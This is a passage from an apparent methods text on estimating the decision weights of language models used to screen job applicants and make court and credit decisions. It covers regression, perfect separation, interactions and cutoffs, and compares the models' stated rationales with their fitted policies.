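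The experimenter should randomize the order of the facts in each application, independently of the applicant's attributes. If experience always comes first and the certificate last, the weight for experience may include an advantage from being at the top of the page. The experimenter should also record the order to test in the regression whether it affected the decisions.

Wording can have a large effect on screening decisions even when the facts are identical. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 candidates with known levels of competence across 17 occupations. They wrote each candidate's resume in five ways: as bullet points, with redundant padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the layout errors that occur when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check rejected any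 version that lost a required fact or added a skill, and 505 of the 510 passed.

Six small open models scored each résumé separately. Chen and Xiao compared the scores of two candidates for the same job and checked whether their order changed when both résumés appeared in a different form. In the main results, it changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, the best at recognising the stronger candidate, still reversed 29.6% of them. Chen and Xiao broke the reversals down by type of rewrite for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Layout errors caused the most, at 47.2%, and padding the fewest, at 25.2%.

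These figures probably overstate how often a rewrite would turn an acceptance into a rejection. A change from a tie to a small difference counts as a reversal, and some of the pairs were equally qualified by design. Two scores can also swap places while both remain well above the pass mark. Chen and Xiao don't report how often the order changes when a model scores the same text twice, so some reversals may be ordinary variation between calls. All six models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, the effect is too large to assume that one phrasing can represent an applicant.

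The remedy is to write several versions of each profile. With five versions, the 192 accounting applicants become 960 texts. Every profile should appear in every version, or the experimenter should assign versions at random, so that strong applicants do not systematically get better prose than weak ones. Differences in wording then tend to average out of the fitted weights, and the regression can include the version as an attribute to measure how much it mattered. The rewrites also need a check like Chen and Xiao's, because a rewrite that adds a skill changes the applicant as well as the wording.

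Finally, the model should judge each application in a fresh context. When *Can AI Judge You?* asked the models to choose between two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last. If the employer's real system compares applicants side by side, the experimenter has to do the same and should randomise the order of the applications. The results will be harder to interpret because each decision depends on the other applications.

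### Control and realism

A crossed pool deliberately differs from the applications an employer receives, and psychologists have argued for decades about how this affects the results. Fritzsche and Brannick (2002), in *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks*, tested the effect in résumé screening. Forty recruiters judged how suitable 60 applicants were for interview, using either résumés or matching profiles of the applicants' attributes. With profiles, the recruiters were more favourable, agreed with one another more and used the information differently, and the attributes accounted for more of the variation in their judgments. Fritzsche and Brannick concluded that results from profiles do not generalise to actual résumés.

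This is a reason to show a language model applicants in the format that the employer's system will receive. A regression may fit very well when the model reads lists of attributes, but part of that fit could arise because the information is already extracted and sorted. The recruiters were people, so we don't know how much the format would change the weight a language model gives each attribute. An experimenter can measure the difference by giving the model the same applicants in both formats.

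Dhami and colleagues raise a deeper objection, first made by Brunswik. People learn to make judgments in a world where cues occur together, and they use one cue in place of another when the first is missing or unreliable. Brunswik thought crossing the cues destroyed the conditions in which this skill works. He wanted researchers to sample situations from ordinary life instead, an approach he called *representative design*. In one experiment, a researcher followed a student for four weeks and stopped her at random moments to ask the size of whatever she was looking at, collecting 180 estimates.

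The evidence that this changes the fitted policy is mixed. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared representative cases with unrepresentative ones, and six reported some difference. In one study, 18 judges in San Diego set bail for invented defendants, and three of the four attributes had a significant effect. In 105 real hearings before five of those judges, only one attribute did. In another study, seven livestock experts seemed to use 9 to 11 attributes when they judged invented pigs from written descriptions, but fewer than three when they judged pigs from photographs.

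Some of these differences may come from the statistics rather than the judges. There were 64 written descriptions but only eight photographs, and eight is far too few to detect the effects of eleven attributes. Correlations among the attributes of real cases would also make it harder for each attribute to reach significance, even if the judge used them all. More reassuringly, students in a study of car purchases gave two attributes different weights depending on whether the cars had realistic combinations of features, but both sets of weights predicted their ratings of further cars equally well.

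Brunswik's objection could also apply to a language model, because the model learned from text in which long experience and senior posts usually appear together. It might treat a file that breaks this pattern as suspicious and weigh the rest of the file differently. But the direct test of a rationale such as "too little experience" is to change experience and nothing else in the file, so representative applicants alone would not be enough.

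As a compromise, McClelland proposes estimating the weights from a crossed pool limited to plausible cases and then applying them to a representative set. For the accounting post, the experimenter could set aside about a hundred applications with realistic career histories, in which experience, age and seniority are correlated as usual, and use the weights to predict the model's decisions on them. If the predictions are much worse than for new applicants from the crossed pool, the weights may not describe how the model treats the people who actually apply.

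## Estimating weights with an additive model

Once the model has judged every applicant in the pool, the experimenter has a table with one row per decision, one column per attribute, and a final column containing 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The experimenter then regresses the final column on the attribute columns. An additive regression leaves out interactions, so each attribute has a single weight that doesn't depend on the applicant's other attributes.

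### Two equations for a yes/no decision

The simpler equation is the linear probability model:

P = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

P is the probability that the model accepts the applicant. The x's are the applicant's attributes, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The intercept, b₀, is the predicted probability for an applicant with none of these attributes, and the other b's are the fitted weights. A weight of 0.2 on the certificate means that having one raises the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points on average.

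An attribute with more than two levels needs a separate x for every level except one, which serves as the baseline. In Hoffmann and colleagues' freelancer experiment, Gemini scored candidates 0.3 to 0.6 points lower out of ten when their daily rate was above or below the client's. With a single weight for the daily rate, the two penalties would largely have cancelled out.

In a crossed pool, the linear weights are differences between averages. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) crossed five yes/no attributes to make 32 applicants for an operations manager's job, and 18 models rated each applicant ten times. Having a degree raised the rating by 2.13 points out of 100. This regression coefficient equals the average rating of the 16 profiles with a degree minus the average of the 16 without.

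The drawback is that predictions can fall below 0 or above 1, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains. The spread of the errors also differs between applicants, so the experimenter should use standard errors that allow for this. Despite both problems, the weights can still be good estimates of the average effects. *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models* (2023) notes that in some situations the linear fit recovers these averages exactly, even though the true relationship is curved.

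Logistic regression keeps the predictions within bounds by applying the additive sum to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The symbols mean the same as before, except that each weight is now a change in the log-odds. If z is the total on the right-hand side, the acceptance probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The effect of a logistic weight on the probability of acceptance depends on the applicant. Suppose a certificate has a weight of 2. An applicant with z = −1 has a 27% chance of acceptance, which a certificate would raise to 73%. A stronger applicant with z = 3 has a 95% chance, which a certificate would raise only to 99%. The usual summary is the *average marginal effect*. For a yes/no attribute, the experimenter computes every applicant's probability with and without the attribute, then averages the differences.

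### Fitting the sixteen profiles

In the invented example from earlier, experience earns 3 points, software skill and a certificate earn 2 each, an unbroken work history earns nothing, and the pass mark is 4. The linear fit to the 16 decisions is

P = −0.25 + 0.5 × experience + 0.5 × software + 0.5 × certificate + 0 × history

The fit gives work history the right weight, and it predicts all 16 decisions correctly if the experimenter counts anything above 0.5 as an acceptance. But the predictions are −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25, depending on how many of the three useful attributes the applicant has, so each one misses the actual decision by 0.25. This lowers R², the share of the variation in the decisions that the equation accounts for, to 0.75. The judge in this example adds up points with perfect consistency, so the unexplained quarter of the variation comes entirely from fitting a straight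 line to a yes/no outcome. An R² of 0.75 on decisions is therefore no evidence that a model departs from an additive rule.

The fit also gives experience the same weight as the other two attributes, although experience earns an extra point. A different estimation method would not detect the extra point, because a scoring rule that gave 1 point for each of the three attributes and required 2 would accept and reject exactly the same people. If the rationales cited experience more often than the certificate, we could not tell from this pool whether the emphasis was justified.

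Giving each attribute more levels can reveal the difference. If each attribute also has a middle level worth half the points, such as a certificate in progress, the three attributes have 27 combinations, and the model accepts 12 of them.

| Level | Accepted, by experience | Accepted, by software skill | Accepted, by certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11% | 22% | 22% |
| half | 33% | 44% | 44% |
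| full | 89% | 67% | 67% |

Raising experience from none to full increases acceptance by 78 percentage points, compared with 44 for each of the other two. Under the equal-points rule, all three increases would be the same. The ratio of 78 to 44 somewhat overstates the true ratio of 3 to 2, but experience does have the largest weight.

### When the decisions separate perfectly

Ordinary logistic regression fails on the 16 profiles because scaling up the weights and intercept together always improves the fit, so no finite set of weights is the best. With a weight of 2 on each of the three useful attributes and an intercept of −3, the equation assigns a probability of 73% to the model's actual decision on each applicant with one or two of the attributes, and 95% on each applicant with none or all three. Doubling the weights and the intercept raises these probabilities to 88% and 99.8%.

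Statisticians call it *perfect separation* when some weighted sum of the attributes is above a cutoff for every acceptance and below it for every rejection. In a weaker form, some cases fall exactly on the cutoff. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that a logistic regression has at least one infinite estimate if and only if the data separate in one of these ways, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) recounts.

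Repeating the 16 applications won't make infinite weight estimates finite if the model makes the same decisions each time, and a larger pool may not either. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression, on about 5.5 million observations. The problem is especially likely with a language model, because if it decides borderline cases consistently, its acceptances and rejections don't overlap.

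Software often reports a finite coefficient when the true estimate is infinite. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, fitted a logistic regression to survey data on visits to a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited, so the true estimate for the fee was infinite. The program stopped after 15 iterations and printed a coefficient of 15.98, a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst who looked only at the p-value would have dismissed the fee as irrelevant, although paying it perfectly predicted a visit.

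The same mistake would invalidate a check of rationales. If a model rejected everyone without a licence and some of the people with one, the licence could have an equally high p-value. The experimenter might then conclude that "no licence" was an unsound reason, even though it had determined the decision every time. Rusch and colleagues explain that when Stata, a widely used statistics package, detects the weaker form of separation, it drops the responsible attribute and its associated cases by default, then fits the rest. They advise against dropping such attributes and recommend routinely checking for separation. Programs can do this before fitting by solving a linear optimisation problem.

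Asking the model for a score instead of a decision is one way to avoid separation. If the model reported the points in the invented example, a linear regression would recover 3, 2, 2 and 0 exactly, with an R² of 1. Adding levels alone would not prevent separation, because a perfectly consistent points rule also separates the 27 combinations.

But a model may not score applicants by the same policy it uses to shortlist them. *Can AI Judge You?* looked for the cutoff on each model's scores that best reproduced its own shortlisting decisions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of acceptances and rejections reproduced correctly, was 98.7% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 91.8% for MiniMax-M3, but only 79.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 78.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Guessing would give 50%. For the last two models, weights fitted to scores are an uncertain guide to the decisions that the rationales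 are supposed to explain.

Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. In Chupilkin's hiring task, every applicant had eight years of relevant experience and all the essential skills. The average rating was 94.68, and 14% of ratings were exactly 100, so no attribute could raise the average much.

Penalised regression works with the decisions themselves. It subtracts a penalty for large weights from the measure of fit, so that the weights stop growing at some point. In ridge regression the experimenter maximises

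log-likelihood − (λ/2) × (b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the equation assigns to the actual decisions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Firth's correction uses a different penalty, whose strength is fixed, and it also reduces the bias of logistic estimates in small samples. The table shows the estimates from these methods for the 16 profiles. In every row, the three useful attributes have equal weights and work history has a weight of zero.

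| Method | Weight on each useful attribute | Average rise in acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probability model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ridge logistic, λ = 1 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| Ridge logistic, λ = 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.42 |
| Firth's logistic | 3.4 | 0.42 |

The penalty shrinks the weights but preserves their relative sizes. With λ = 1, the estimated effect of each attribute on acceptance is less than half the true effect. An experimenter who needs to know how much an attribute changes the acceptance rate should therefore report the plain differences in acceptance rate from the crossed pool alongside any penalised weights.

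### Comparing two models

Raw logistic weights also mislead when the experimenter compares one language model with another. Suppose two models usually make the decisions in the example on the 16 profiles, but the first departs from its usual decision in 10% of runs and the second in 5%. With many runs, these departures make the decisions overlap, so ordinary logistic regression has a finite solution. It gives each useful attribute a weight of about 2.9 for the first model and 4.4 for the second. The second model's weights are about 50% larger only because its decisions are more consistent, but the experimenter could misread them as showing that every attribute matters more to its decisions.

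Logistic regression measures weights against the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, describes the decision as the result of a hidden score:

y* = α + βx + σε

An applicant passes if the hidden score y* = α + Σβx + σε is above zero. Each x is an attribute, β is its true weight, α is a constant, ε is random variation of a standard size, and σ scales ε to its real size. Since the hidden score has no natural units, the regression can estimate only β/σ, so doubling σ halves every coefficient even if the true weights stay the same.

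Leaving an attribute out of the equation has a similar effect, even in a crossed pool. Mood invented data in which intelligence and sex both affected whether students went to university but were unrelated to each other. Adding sex to the regression raised the coefficient for intelligence from 0.80 to 0.99. In a linear regression, adding an unrelated variable would have left it essentially unchanged. The coefficients also depend on who is in the pool. In simulations of medical treatment, *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) found that the odds ratio, another way of expressing a logistic coefficient, changed over time as the remaining patients became more alike, even though the treatment's true effect on any given patient stayed the same.

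Average marginal effects avoid most of this. In another of Mood's examples, adding an unrelated variable increased a coefficient from 0.626 to 1.005 but changed the average marginal effect only from 0.143 to 0.142. For the two imaginary models, each useful attribute raises acceptance by 40 percentage points in one and 45 in the other. The difference is modest but real, because a less consistent model responds less reliably to a certificate.

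These effects still depend on how lenient the model is. If the pass mark in the invented example fell from 4 points to 2, anyone with at least one useful attribute would pass, and the effect of each attribute would drop from 50 percentage points to 25, even though the points it earns would be the same. It is therefore safest to compare two models by the relative weight each gives to the attributes, such as whether experience counts for more than the certificate. Random variation rescales all of a model's logistic weights by the same factor, so it does not change their order or ratios.

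### Measures of importance

Ranking the attributes is one way to summarise a fit. Hoffmann and colleagues ranked each one by its largest coefficient at any level, compared with a strong reference candidate. Too little experience came first, lowering a freelancer's score by 2.25 points out of ten, followed by having no reputation on the platform (1.2 points) and an unsuitable set of skills (0.7). More experience than the client wanted raised the score by only 0.07.

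That ranking depends on the chosen levels as much as on the judge. The clients asked for at least five years of experience, and the freelancers had one, five or nine. If the least experienced freelancers had three years instead of one, the penalty would probably have been smaller, and reputation might have come first. In the 27 combinations above, experience has the largest effect when all three of its levels are included. With only the none and half levels of experience, it would have raised acceptance by 22 percentage points and full software skill would have raised it by 50, under the same points rule.

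Some researchers use standardised weights, which express each effect relative to how much the attribute and the decisions vary. Others divide R² among the attributes. In the 16 profiles, each useful attribute accounts for 25% of the variation in decisions. If only a quarter of applicants had a certificate, its share would fall to 20%, even though a certificate would still raise acceptance by 50 percentage points. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) tested this problem on 14 people, who judged cases under three patterns of correlation between the attributes. Their standardised weights and simple correlations changed significantly between patterns, but their raw weights did not.

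The most useful figure for testing rationales is the raw change in acceptance rate between two named levels of an attribute, such as "five years of experience instead of two raises acceptance by 30 percentage points". A rationale might contain a claim of this kind, and readers are unlikely to mistake the figure for a measure of how important experience is in general.

### Unstable decisions and held-out prediction

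Random variation between runs limits how well any equation can predict a model's decisions. If a model gives its usual decision on each of the 16 profiles in 90% of runs, even a perfect account of its policy will predict only 90% of decisions correctly. The highest possible R² for single decisions falls to 0.64, and the additive linear fit reaches 0.48 instead of 0.75. Averaging ten runs of each profile and fitting the acceptance rates raises the highest possible R² to about 0.95.

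Research on people has often neglected this limit. *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique* (Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues, 2021) found that only 164 of 955 policy-capturing studies reported test-retest reliability, the correlation between a judge's answers to the same cases on two occasions. The average was 0.78. If the differences between occasions are random, even the best equation can account for only about 78% of the variation in one set of answers. When a study doesn't report reliability, readers can't tell whether the equation fits poorly because the judge was inconsistent or because the equation is wrong. Reliability was higher in studies done on paper than online, and when people said what they would do rather than reporting attitudes or perceptions.

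Repeated calls measure a language model's reliability. *Can AI Judge You?* used them even with temperature, the setting that controls random sampling, at zero, because outputs can still vary. In Hoffmann and colleagues' data, an additive regression accounted for 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores. Few scores differed between runs, and the regression used the average of three runs, so differences between runs can explain very little of the remaining 10%.

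A good fit to the decisions used to estimate the weights may also be partly luck, particularly when there are many attributes and few applicants. The standard safeguard is to test the regression on decisions that were not used to fit it. In five-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the applicants into five groups, fits the weights on four, predicts the decisions for the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been predicted once. All rewrites and repeated runs of one profile must stay in the same group, because otherwise the regression would be tested on applicants effectively already used to fit it.

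Accuracy can overstate how well the equation predicts the model's decisions. If a model rejects 95% of applicants, an equation that always predicts rejection will be right 95% of the time but contain no information about the weights. A better measure is the AUC, the chance that the equation gives a randomly chosen accepted applicant a higher probability of acceptance than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

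### Weights fitted to court and credit decisions

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, applied these methods to language models in two institutions, a court and a bank. They fitted one ridge logistic regression to the institution's past decisions and one to each model's decisions on the same cases. To compare the two sets of weights they used cosine similarity:

cos θ = (b_org · b_LLM) / (‖b_org‖ × ‖b_LLM‖)

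The numerator multiplies the institution's weight on each attribute by the model's and adds up the products. Each term in the denominator is the length of one list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Multiplying all of one judge's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the result, so the measure avoids the scaling problem that affects raw logistic weights. It can be insensitive to smaller differences, though. For example, the cosine between the invented rule's points (3, 2, 2, 0) and equal points (1, 1, 1, 0) is 0.98.

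The court cases were 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes/no features on matters such as delay and legal counsel. Ten models decided the cases, and their cosines ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models whose weights resembled the court's reached the court's verdict more often, with a correlation of 0.85 across models and prompts. The regression of the court's own decisions had an AUC of 0.714, so the coded features left out much of what decided the cases.

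Weller and Barkett also tried to change the models' weights. When the prompt listed which features the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators, eight of the ten models moved closer to the court, and the cosine for GPT-5.4-nano rose by 0.906. Telling models how their own weights differed and asking them to correct themselves was less dependable. Six improved, but the cosine for Grok 4.1 Fast fell by 0.346 from 0.842.

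The credit decisions came from a German data set with 20 attributes per borrower, including age, sex and foreign-worker status. Five models classified the borrowers as good or bad risks, and the main comparison used 300 of each. The models' weights were almost unrelated to the bank's, with cosine similarities between −0.246 and 0.057. Their accuracy was between 44% and 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

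The five models' decisions were highly predictable from the attributes. In five-fold cross-validation, the AUC was between 0.907 and 0.944 for the models, compared with 0.776 for the bank. A model can therefore follow a consistent policy while being no better than chance at the task. The models also differed greatly in leniency. Of the 600 borrowers, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 33 (5.5%) and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. Because 33 approvals are very few for estimating the weights of 20 attributes, DeepSeek's individual weights are much less certain than its AUC of 0.930 might suggest.

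Describing the bank's policy in the prompt moved every model's weights towards it, but no model's cosine with the policy was above 0.21 afterwards. The models relied more on the borrower's checking account and the length of the loan. They did not adopt the bank's reliance on foreign-worker status, and four of the five gave it less weight than before. Weller and Barkett can't say whether this reflects training against discrimination or a more general difficulty following an institution's policy.

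They also collected the models' own labels of how heavily each attribute weighed in a case. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status "high" in 56.8% of cases, and they present this as a divergence between stated and actual policy. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the label clearly conflicts only with the weights fitted after the model saw the bank's policy. That attribute's share of Claude's fitted weights was 0.15 before that, slightly more than the bank's own 0.13, and 0.03 afterwards. They leave a systematic comparison of cited factors with fitted weights to future work.

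Both sets of cases were historical rather than crossed pools, so some attributes were correlated. Large loans tend to run for longer, for example. When two attributes are correlated, ridge regression tends to divide the weight between them even if the judge used only one. This does little harm to predictions for similar borrowers, so the high AUCs are probably sound. But it makes the individual weights harder to trust, and a test of rationales depends on those weights.

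## Testing for interactions and hard cutoffs

An additive equation gives each attribute a single weight, which can be badly wrong for a particular applicant. Suppose the accounting post requires a licence, and the model rejects everyone who lacks one. Among licensed applicants it follows the points rule from the 16-profile example, so experience raises the acceptance rate by 50 percentage points. Among unlicensed applicants experience has no effect. If half the pool has a licence, an additive regression gives experience a weight of 25 points, the average of the two. If the model rejects an unlicensed applicant and gives "too little experience" as the reason, it is citing an attribute with a substantial weight, but no amount of experience would have changed the decision.

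Experience and the licence interact here, since the effect of each depends on the other. Before using a fitted weight to judge the model's rationale for an applicant, an experimenter has to check whether the weight holds for that applicant.

### Two kinds of cutoff

Psychologists distinguish two cutoff rules. Under a *conjunctive* rule, the judge accepts only applicants who meet every requirement. Under a *disjunctive* rule, one outstanding quality is enough. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed regression equations for both in 1970. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, gives the conjunctive one as

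log y = b₁ log x₁ + b₂ log x₂ + … + bₙ log xₙ

Here y is the judge's rating, the x's are the attributes and the b's are their weights. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so one very low attribute pulls down the whole rating. If two attributes are scored from 1 to 10 and each has a weight of 0.5, an applicant with 5 on both gets a rating of 5, but one with 9 and 1 gets 3, although both average 5.

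The disjunctive equation is usually written

log y = −b₁ log(a₁ − x₁) − b₂ log(a₂ − x₂) − … − bₙ log(aₙ − xₙ)

where each a is a constant just above the attribute's highest possible value. The rating climbs steeply as any attribute approaches its maximum. With both constants at 11 and the same weights, the uneven applicant now comes out ahead, at 0.22 against 0.17.

Both equations are smooth approximations designed for ratings, and neither works on decisions coded 0 and 1 because zero has no logarithm. Ganzach and Czaczkes (1995), in *On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies*, compared both equations with two alternatives on 12 data sets. One alternative keeps the additive equation and adds a term for the scatter in an applicant's attribute values. A negative weight on this term means that uneven applicants get lower ratings, as they would under a conjunctive rule.

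The type of rule determines how much a single reason can explain. Under a conjunctive rule, "no licence" fully explains a rejection, because the model rejects everyone without one. Getting a licence may still not be enough, since the applicant may lack another requirement too. Under an additive rule, a single missing attribute is usually only part of the explanation, as Ana's missing experience was. Under a disjunctive rule, one qualifying strength fully explains an acceptance. A rejected applicant lacks all of the qualifying strengths and could have been accepted with any one of them.

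People often combine cutoffs with weighing. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which participants thought aloud while choosing. They tended to first discard options that failed some requirement, then weigh the advantages and disadvantages of those that remained. Time pressure, incomplete data and a large number of options all seemed to encourage cutoffs. A language model that reads a job advertisement with separate lists of required and preferred qualifications could easily follow the same two steps, as in the licence example.

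### How a pass mark creates interactions

The usual test for an interaction adds a product term to the regression. With two yes/no attributes the equation becomes

P = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

The new coefficient, b₁₂, is the change in the effect of x₁ when x₂ goes from 0 to 1. For experience and the licence it is 0.5, because experience raises acceptance by 50 percentage points for applicants with a licence and has no effect for those without one. A *saturated* model includes the product of every combination of attributes. It has as many coefficients as profiles, so it fits the acceptance rates perfectly.

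For the original 16 profiles, the saturated model is

P = experience × software + experience × certificate + software × certificate − 2 × experience × software × certificate

Every attribute has a main effect of 0, each pair of useful attributes has a coefficient of 1, and the interaction of all three has a coefficient of −2. All terms involving work history are 0. If these coefficients described the policy directly, experience would have no value in itself, and the model would reward certain combinations but penalise applicants with all three useful attributes.

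The model adds 3 points for experience whatever else is in the file. The interactions come entirely from the pass mark of 4. Adding experience to an empty file brings the total to 3, so the applicant still fails. Adding it to a file with only a certificate raises the total from 2 to 5, so the applicant passes. If the applicant already has both the certificate and software skill, the total goes from 4 to 7 and the decision stays the same. The three-way interaction coefficient is −2 only because the three pairwise coefficients would otherwise add up to a predicted probability of 3 for an applicant with all three attributes.

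The coefficients also depend on how the attributes are coded. In an equation with product terms and 0/1 coding, b₁ is the effect of x₁ for an applicant with none of the other attributes. If the experimenter codes each attribute as −½ and +½ instead, each main effect is an average over the whole crossed pool.

| Term | Coded 0 and 1 | Coded −½ and +½ |
|---|---|---|
| Each useful attribute alone | 0 | 0.5 |
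| Each pair of useful attributes | 1 | 0 |
| All three useful attributes | −2 | −2 |

The two versions make identical predictions for all 16 applicants. The pairwise terms are zero in the second because experience raises the acceptance rate by an average of 50 percentage points with or without software skill. An experimenter who included pairwise products but no three-way term would get zero for every pair under either coding, and might conclude that there were no interactions. It is safer to report the interaction using acceptance rates for named groups, for example by giving the effect of experience among applicants with only a certificate, because those rates don't change with the coding.

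Since any two of the three useful attributes are enough to pass, someone could also describe the policy without points, as "accept anyone who has at least two of the three". Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, study rules of this type and show that the same one can be written in two ways:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 ≥ 0

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 1 ≥ 0

The first equation contains only main effects and the second only interactions, but they accept the same applicants. Because the pool already includes every possible profile, no further yes/no decisions could favour one equation over the other. Fractional designs can also confound main effects with interactions, but they do so because some profiles are missing. Adding levels to the attributes helps to distinguish a counting rule from a points rule. In the earlier pool of 27 applicants, who had none, half or full marks on each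 attribute, the points rule accepts 12. No rule that classes each level as acceptable or unacceptable and then counts the acceptable ones accepts the same 12.

Logistic regression removes some of these interactions. In the earlier logistic example, the certificate helped a weaker applicant far more than a strong one, which is a large interaction in probabilities but disappears in log-odds. If the model's random variation affects the applicant's total before it is compared with the pass mark, the log-odds are roughly additive and the product terms should be close to zero. Borderline applicants would then get mixed decisions across runs, and their acceptance rates could show that experience adds more to the total than a certificate does.

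But the variation may not work that way. Suppose the model departs from its usual decision in 10% of runs, regardless of how close the applicant is to the pass mark. The saturated logistic model then has main effects of 0, pairwise terms of 4.4 and a three-way term of −8.8, so the interactions remain. The experimenter should therefore check which applicants get mixed decisions before assuming that using log-odds has removed the interactions.

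The interactions in acceptance rates are still useful for testing rationales. A rejected applicant needs to know whether more experience would have changed the decision, and that does depend on the certificate. But these interactions don't show that the model gives experience a different weight for applicants who have a certificate.

### Testing a model's decisions

The simplest test for a cutoff, which needs no regression, is whether the model rejects every applicant without a licence, even those who are strong in every other way. If it does, the licence is a cutoff as far as this pool can show. A rule that gave 8 points for a licence and raised the pass mark to 12 would make the same decisions. The difference doesn't matter for a rationale, because "no licence" is enough to explain every rejection of an unlicensed applicant in the pool.

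With graded attributes, the experimenter can look for the lowest level of experience that the model accepts and see whether it depends on the rest of the file. Under a cutoff rule it would be the same for everyone who met the other requirements. For the 27 applicants it varies:

| Points from software skill and certificate | Least experience accepted |
|---|---|
| 4 | none |
| 3 | half |
| 1 or 2 | full |
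| 0 | no level is enough |

The model demands less experience as the other attributes improve, so they compensate for it.

If the decisions are stable across runs, the experimenter can also test whether any allocation of points could produce them, using the same linear optimisation that detects perfect separation. The four decisions described earlier fail this test. One rule that would produce them is "accept anyone with both experience and software skill, or with both a certificate and an unbroken history". This rule contains an interaction that a pass mark could not have created. The interaction is easy to miss because an additive rule that gives experience and software skill 2 points each and the other two attributes 1 each, with a pass mark of 4, gets 15 of the 16 profiles right.

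When decisions vary between runs, the experimenter has to test for interactions with product terms and allow for chance findings. The six attributes in the accounting pool of 192 applicants form 15 pairs, which require 32 product terms because experience has three levels and there are four groups of names. If none of the interactions were real, testing each term at the 5% level would produce 1.6 significant results on average, and at least one about 80% of the time if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so only p-values below 0.0016 would count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It also helps to choose a few interactions in advance, such as those between the name and each qualification, and test only these.

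Ogilvie ran into this problem with human judges. In two experiments, participants rated the expected job performance of 40 college graduates from six scores, for dependability, experience, references, oral communication, class standing and intelligence. The additive equation generally fitted better than Einhorn's conjunctive one, though the two did equally well in some conditions, including one in the first experiment where the instructions stressed the consequences of a wrong decision. Ogilvie then built a separate equation with interaction terms for each participant, and these fitted most participants best. But the interactions followed no pattern across participants, and he acknowledged that they might be spurious. With 40 cases and 15 possible pairs of scores, a search will usually find some product that improves the fit. He had criticised "haphazard searches" for such terms in earlier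 research.

Held-out prediction is a better test. The experimenter fits one equation with the product terms and one without, then compares how well they predict the language model's decisions on applicants left out of the fitting. If the product terms reflect chance, they will make those predictions worse. The saturated model can't be tested this way because it needs a coefficient for every profile, including the ones left out.

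A *random forest* can search for interactions that the experimenter didn't specify. It averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the applicants using a random subset of the attributes at each branch. A tree can capture an interaction by branching on the licence first and then on experience among licensed applicants only. If the forest predicts decisions on new applicants clearly better than the additive equation does, the experimenter should look for the reason. If it doesn't, the interactions are probably too small to matter much, although in a small pool the forest can predict worse just because it needs more applicants than the equation does to approximate a sum.

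For accept/reject decisions, the baseline for the forest should be an additive logistic regression, because a forest could easily beat the linear probability model on the 16 profiles even when the underlying points are additive.

### Why additive equations fit judges who do not add

A close fit by an additive equation is weak evidence that the judge makes decisions by adding up separate factors. Dawes (1972) gave three reasons why additive equations fit so many kinds of judgment in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*.

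Most importantly, linear models approximate any *conditionally monotone* relationship. Dawes defines this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* as a relationship in which higher values on each attribute go with higher values of the judgment, whatever the other attributes are. Most hiring criteria work like this. More relevant experience seldom counts against applicants, even if it helps some more than others, so an additive equation at least gets the direction of the effect right for everyone.

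Dawes's second reason is that random error in the judgments shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, which leaves their pattern intact. The third is that measurement error in the attributes can hide cutoffs. He and Mark Gold examined a rule that accepts only cases above a cutoff on both of two attributes. On a graph, the boundary around the accepted cases is a right-angled corner, but as measurement error increases, the best boundary becomes a curve and eventually looks almost like the straight line of an additive rule. This could easily happen with a language model. The models in *Can AI Judge You?* often failed to detect that a required qualification was missing, and a model that applied strict cutoffs to what it detected would seem to accept some applicants who fell short.

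An experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Dawes describes, shows how far the approximation can go. The experimenters drew ellipses and gave each one a value of

ij + jk + ik

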